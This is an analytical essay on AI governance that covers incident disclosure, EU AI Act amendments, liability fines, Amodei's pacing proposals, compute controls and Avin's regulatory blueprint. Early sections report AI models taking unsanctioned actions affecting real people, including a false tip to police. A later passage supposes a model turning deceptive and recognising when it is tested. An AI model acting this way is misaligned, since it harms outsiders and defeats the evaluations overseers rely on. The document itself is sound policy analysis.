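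The call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. A rule requiring companies to notify those affected within three days of discovery would therefore have saved only six days. Anonymous reporting would not have helped the police, since they needed to know which tip was false. The bigger failure was that nobody had noticed what the model did. In August Anthropic had admitted that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. An audit trail is of little use for catching incidents if nobody reads it, and a company that reviews one transcript in twenty at random has a 5% chance of catching any particular one-off incident.

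Voluntary reports also let a company choose what outsiders see. In October Anthropic decided which cases to describe, judged for itself that they had "minimal real-world impact", and did not name the organisations involved. Its reasons were sensible, since the organisations had asked for anonymity and naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. But an outsider cannot check a case without knowing where it happened. The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police found the tip in their own records and spoke publicly. A company whose reports are all true may still have left incidents out, and Brundage and colleagues concede that showing that a record is complete would require additional mechanisms.

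These disclosures were embarrassing, and a company has little reason to invent failures, so the reported incidents are believable, but others may have gone unreported. Outsiders with their own access are a better safeguard. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which Avin had been due to join in 2024, disclosed an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. The model had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which was published alongside an independent report. Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, because the institute had the records.

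METR's investigation goes further in some ways. Anthropic agreed to let it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. This lets METR look for what the company left out. But Anthropic chose to grant this access, and a company with more to hide could refuse unless the law required outside testing before deployment.

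## When to regulate AI, and by what means

A law could require AI companies to admit outside testers, but legislators would have to decide when to pass it and what else it should cover. In the interview, Avin argued for regulating before AI starts to change society quickly, with rules that officials can easily update. Avin also suggested fines, a duty to prove safety, and controls on chips before data.

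### Acting before the change

Avin compared fast AI progress to an explosion, which people have to regulate before it happens. Once AI is transforming the world "month by month or week by week", it is too late to start regulating it, unless regulators have very powerful AI of their own to help them keep up.

The premise that regulators are slow is well supported, both by how governments behave in Avin's game and by real legislation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force over three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft barely covered. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the same delay would now cover more than six years of progress at the old rate. AI could help officials draft and monitor rules, but much of the delay comes from getting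 governments and parliaments to agree.

The argument's other two premises are that regulators who act very early don't know enough to find a good solution, and that those who act late find the technology locked in. Together they form the Collingridge dilemma, which the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples is an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. People could see the dust and deal with it. By the time they understood what cars would do to cities and the air, millions of jobs and journeys depended on cars.

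Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the first half of the dilemma in June 2026, writing that it had been difficult to design the right policies while AI's radical effects were not yet present. Many safety advocates had therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. By the time he wrote, Amodei considered these measures insufficient, and he complained that legislation "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

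Avin proposed passing rules early and making them easy to scale up or adapt. Governments in 2022 already cared about AI because of bias and privacy, and Avin wanted the resulting rules to be "future ready". Avin wanted to avoid a rigid law that still covered only privacy in a world of giant drone swarms and highly manipulative chatbots.

Collingridge's remedy went further, because he also wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. Updating a law corrects only the law, not the technology. If a company has published a model's files, anyone can keep a copy, and amending the law will not get the copies back. Avin's remedy therefore works best while someone still controls the system.

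### What happened when the EU updated its rules

In November 2025, the Commission proposed an amendment to the AI Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original law.

The amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December. Legislators noticed a harm that the Act did not clearly prohibit and dealt with it in about a year, which is roughly what Avin hoped for.

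The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment came into force. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

There was a reasonable case for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. But companies also learned from it that a deadline can move if enough of them miss it. The ban protected sympathetic victims from a practice that few people defended, whereas the high-risk duties cost many companies money and protect people who mostly never learn that software turned them down. Making a law easy to change helps whoever is best organised to change it, and that may not be the people facing the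 newest risk.

One possible fix is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A regulator could be allowed to extend the rules to a new danger within weeks, while removing or delaying a duty would need a full vote. This would bring back some of the lock-in that Avin wanted to avoid, since badly aimed duties would also be hard to remove. That drawback is probably acceptable for irreversible harms, but probably not for hiring software.

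### Fines and red tape

Avin proposed "misalignment fines" and "alignment red tape". The fines would make a company pay for the harm its system causes to outsiders, a cost that economists call an externality. The red tape would make a company prove that its system is safe, secure and aligned before deploying it and profiting from it. The more powerful the system, the more proof the company would have to provide.

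Fines alone work well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company has $10 billion and faces two dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening.

| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Average harm, at a 1% chance | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Most the company could pay | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Average fine, at a 1% chance | $50 million | $100 million |
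| Cost of preventing it | $40 million | $500 million |

The company spends $40 million to prevent the accident, because that is less than the average fine. It does not spend $500 million to prevent the catastrophe, because doing so would save it only $100 million on average, although it would save everyone else far more. Raising the fine makes no difference, since the company cannot pay more than it has, and nobody would collect a fine after human extinction. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit somewhat, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

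Prison is one penalty that doesn't depend on how much money a company has, and Avin called it "a very strong motivator" for people who build medical AI. But a court would still have to establish who caused the harm, and in the hospital example it would struggle to decide which of the two systems' makers to punish.

Red tape avoids these problems by acting before the harm, but it requires proof that nobody yet knows how to give for the most advanced systems. If a regulator insisted on real proof, the requirement would amount to a ban. If it accepted weak evidence, companies would produce a lot of paperwork without making their systems much safer. The standard of evidence therefore matters more than the principle of requiring proof, and someone will have to revise that standard as testing improves.

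Avin tied the duty to deployment and profit, but a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the damage Anthropic's internal research model did during a test.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

A plan that Amodei published in November 2026 would begin earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in more detail. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee.

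The other two elements Amodei wants are limits on speed. The first would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The second would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way to do this is to make a company wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. If a company produced a new model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days at most and slow progress by up to a third. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

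Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait and moved the training of its next model from November to January. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone, but Anthropic started without waiting for its rivals.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by keeping competitors out. He thinks that safety is up to developers and that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

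The charge fits the testing requirement better than the waiting period, because testing has large fixed costs. Spending $50 million on it would hardly matter to a company with $50 billion in revenue, but would take half the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million. However, a start-up would have to do the testing only if it built a frontier model, which it probably couldn't afford anyway. The waiting period would mostly burden the leaders and give others time to catch up, so it would be a strange request from a company that only wanted to protect its lead.

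The industry-wide speed limit is more suspect, because it could preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on companies that train models on a rival's outputs, and both would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would override state laws on the safety functions it covers, but leave matters such as child safety to the states. This would spare companies from having to follow different state rules on those functions, but companies that wanted weaker rules would need to weaken only the federal law.

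Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei, as Sacks does, but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf's seems the better response to a conflict of interest. Amodei also says that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, since one company's defection could endanger the public.

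Any such law would be hard to enact in the United States. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

### Why start with compute

Officials need something they can measure in order to enforce limits on AI. Avin preferred compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI, because it is physical. Someone with one chip who wants a second must get it from a factory, whereas copying a folder of data costs almost nothing.

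Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, developed this into a full case. Avin is the sixteenth of 19 authors, listed roughly in order of contribution, and authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. They give four reasons why governments can control compute:

- Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. One with 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
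- Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and one company makes the large majority of them.

Governments could use this control to see who is developing advanced AI, direct chips towards beneficial projects, or stop a dangerous training run. But Sastry and colleagues also warn that finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing, and that monitoring them closely could threaten privacy.

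Rented chips show both the strength of the approach and how slowly governments use it. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a few weeks after the interview, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. By 2023 researchers had proposed closing this gap by making cloud companies check their customers. A US rule to address it took effect only on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

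The rule is possible because a rented chip stays in its owner's building, and the owner can cut off the customer. The rule could also have a large effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

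Developers can use distillation to get around controls on compute. A developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger model, in the form of text, which is easy to copy. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale".

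An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Either way, distillation supports Avin's view that data is harder to control than compute. It also means that controlling compute is not enough, because valuable data can leave through an ordinary customer account.

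A more basic difficulty is that developers keep learning to do more with less compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had used that much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same figure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the largest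 Claude models may still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

The reply is fair, but the worry remains. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by five every year, then after two years 800 chips could reach the same level in the same time. Those 800 chips would be much easier to hide, and a fixed threshold would miss them. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, as Avin's argument for updatable rules suggests, but would eventually have to monitor a great many ordinary computers.

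Regulators could instead look at a company's total compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift much of it from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, which they think would most likely not be enough. This approach fits Kaplan's evidence better than a threshold for each model, since he still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It would do little about a small developer outside the scheme that copies the resulting methods.

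Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but noted that loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Outsiders also cannot measure loss from a satellite photograph or an electricity bill, so they would need access to the company.

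### Avin's 2023 blueprint

In July 2023, ten months after the interview, Avin combined many of these ideas in a flowchart for regulating civilian AI within one country. In *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023), Avin described it as a first draft and an "opinionated take", and invited readers to comment or make their own versions. The chart, *AI Regulation*, follows a model through six stages.

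1. **Before training.** Companies that supply compute check their customers and refuse any developer on a sanctions list. Models with low expected risk leave the scheme. A developer needs permission to train a high-risk model, from a regulator or through peer review, and must give the regulator a risk assessment that an auditor has reviewed. Training a very high-risk model is a serious crime.
2. **Broad training.** The developer first trains the smallest useful version and has outsiders evaluate it. It then trains larger versions step by step, with an evaluation along the way. If unexpected risks appear, it stops, tells the regulator, publishes a careful warning and funds research into the problem.
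3. **Specialisation.** An external auditor checks the plan for training the model on particular tasks. The developer stops if this produces perverse behaviour.
4. **Before deployment.** Experts try to elicit harmful behaviour, and members of the public see demonstrations and give their views. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the developer prepares a controlled form of access.
5. **Exclusivity.** The developer releases the model gradually and has some years in which only it may offer the model. It monitors misuse and is liable for harm caused by its negligence.
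6. **Public domain.** Auditors then reassess the model at regular intervals. If it seems safe, the developer or someone else publishes it. If it seems dangerous, a national body or an international consortium takes it over.

The most original idea is in the fifth and sixth stages, which Avin modelled on drug patents and the cheaper generic medicines that follow them. A temporary monopoly compensates the developer for the cost of the earlier checks, and its expiry limits the developer's power. The monopoly also delays open publication, which nobody can reverse, until there are years of evidence from use. Auditors could still be wrong, since someone may later find a dangerous use for a model that looked harmless.

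Of the 15 prerequisites on the chart, Avin marked nine as not started and six as in progress. Work had begun on groups of auditors and red-team experts, for example, but not on the law to create a regulator, the licences, or the capacity to detect illegal training. The blueprint also depends on someone classifying a model's risk before the model exists. Avin acknowledged that compute was a crude measure and that there was no agreed compute threshold for danger, and thought that rules should ideally depend on specific capabilities.

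Avin meant the scheme to address unexpected dangerous behaviour, misuse by known or poorly resourced people, the shock of a surprise release, and the concentration of power in developers' hands. None of its steps restricts a developer's use of an unreleased model to build the next one, a gap that Amodei's waiting period would fill.

Avin also listed four threats that the blueprint did not address. One was the use of models for national security, which a scheme for civilian AI does not cover. Another was misuse by unknown people with large resources, who could avoid a customer check by using a front company or their own chips.

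The third was a model that becomes deceptive between one training step and the next, without warning. The blueprint relies on problems appearing in small models before large ones, so it would fail if the change were this sudden. Smaller steps would help only if the evaluations could detect deception, which is less likely when a model recognises that it is being tested.

The last was conflict between countries caused by fear of "falling behind". A strict licensing system in one country could make that fear worse, because its companies would slow down while foreign ones did not. Amodei proposes combining domestic limits with tighter controls on China's access to chips. That might preserve an American lead long enough to use it on safety, but it gives China more reason to fear falling behind. In Intelligence Rising, teams playing China sometimes responded to a shortage of chips by invading Taiwan.
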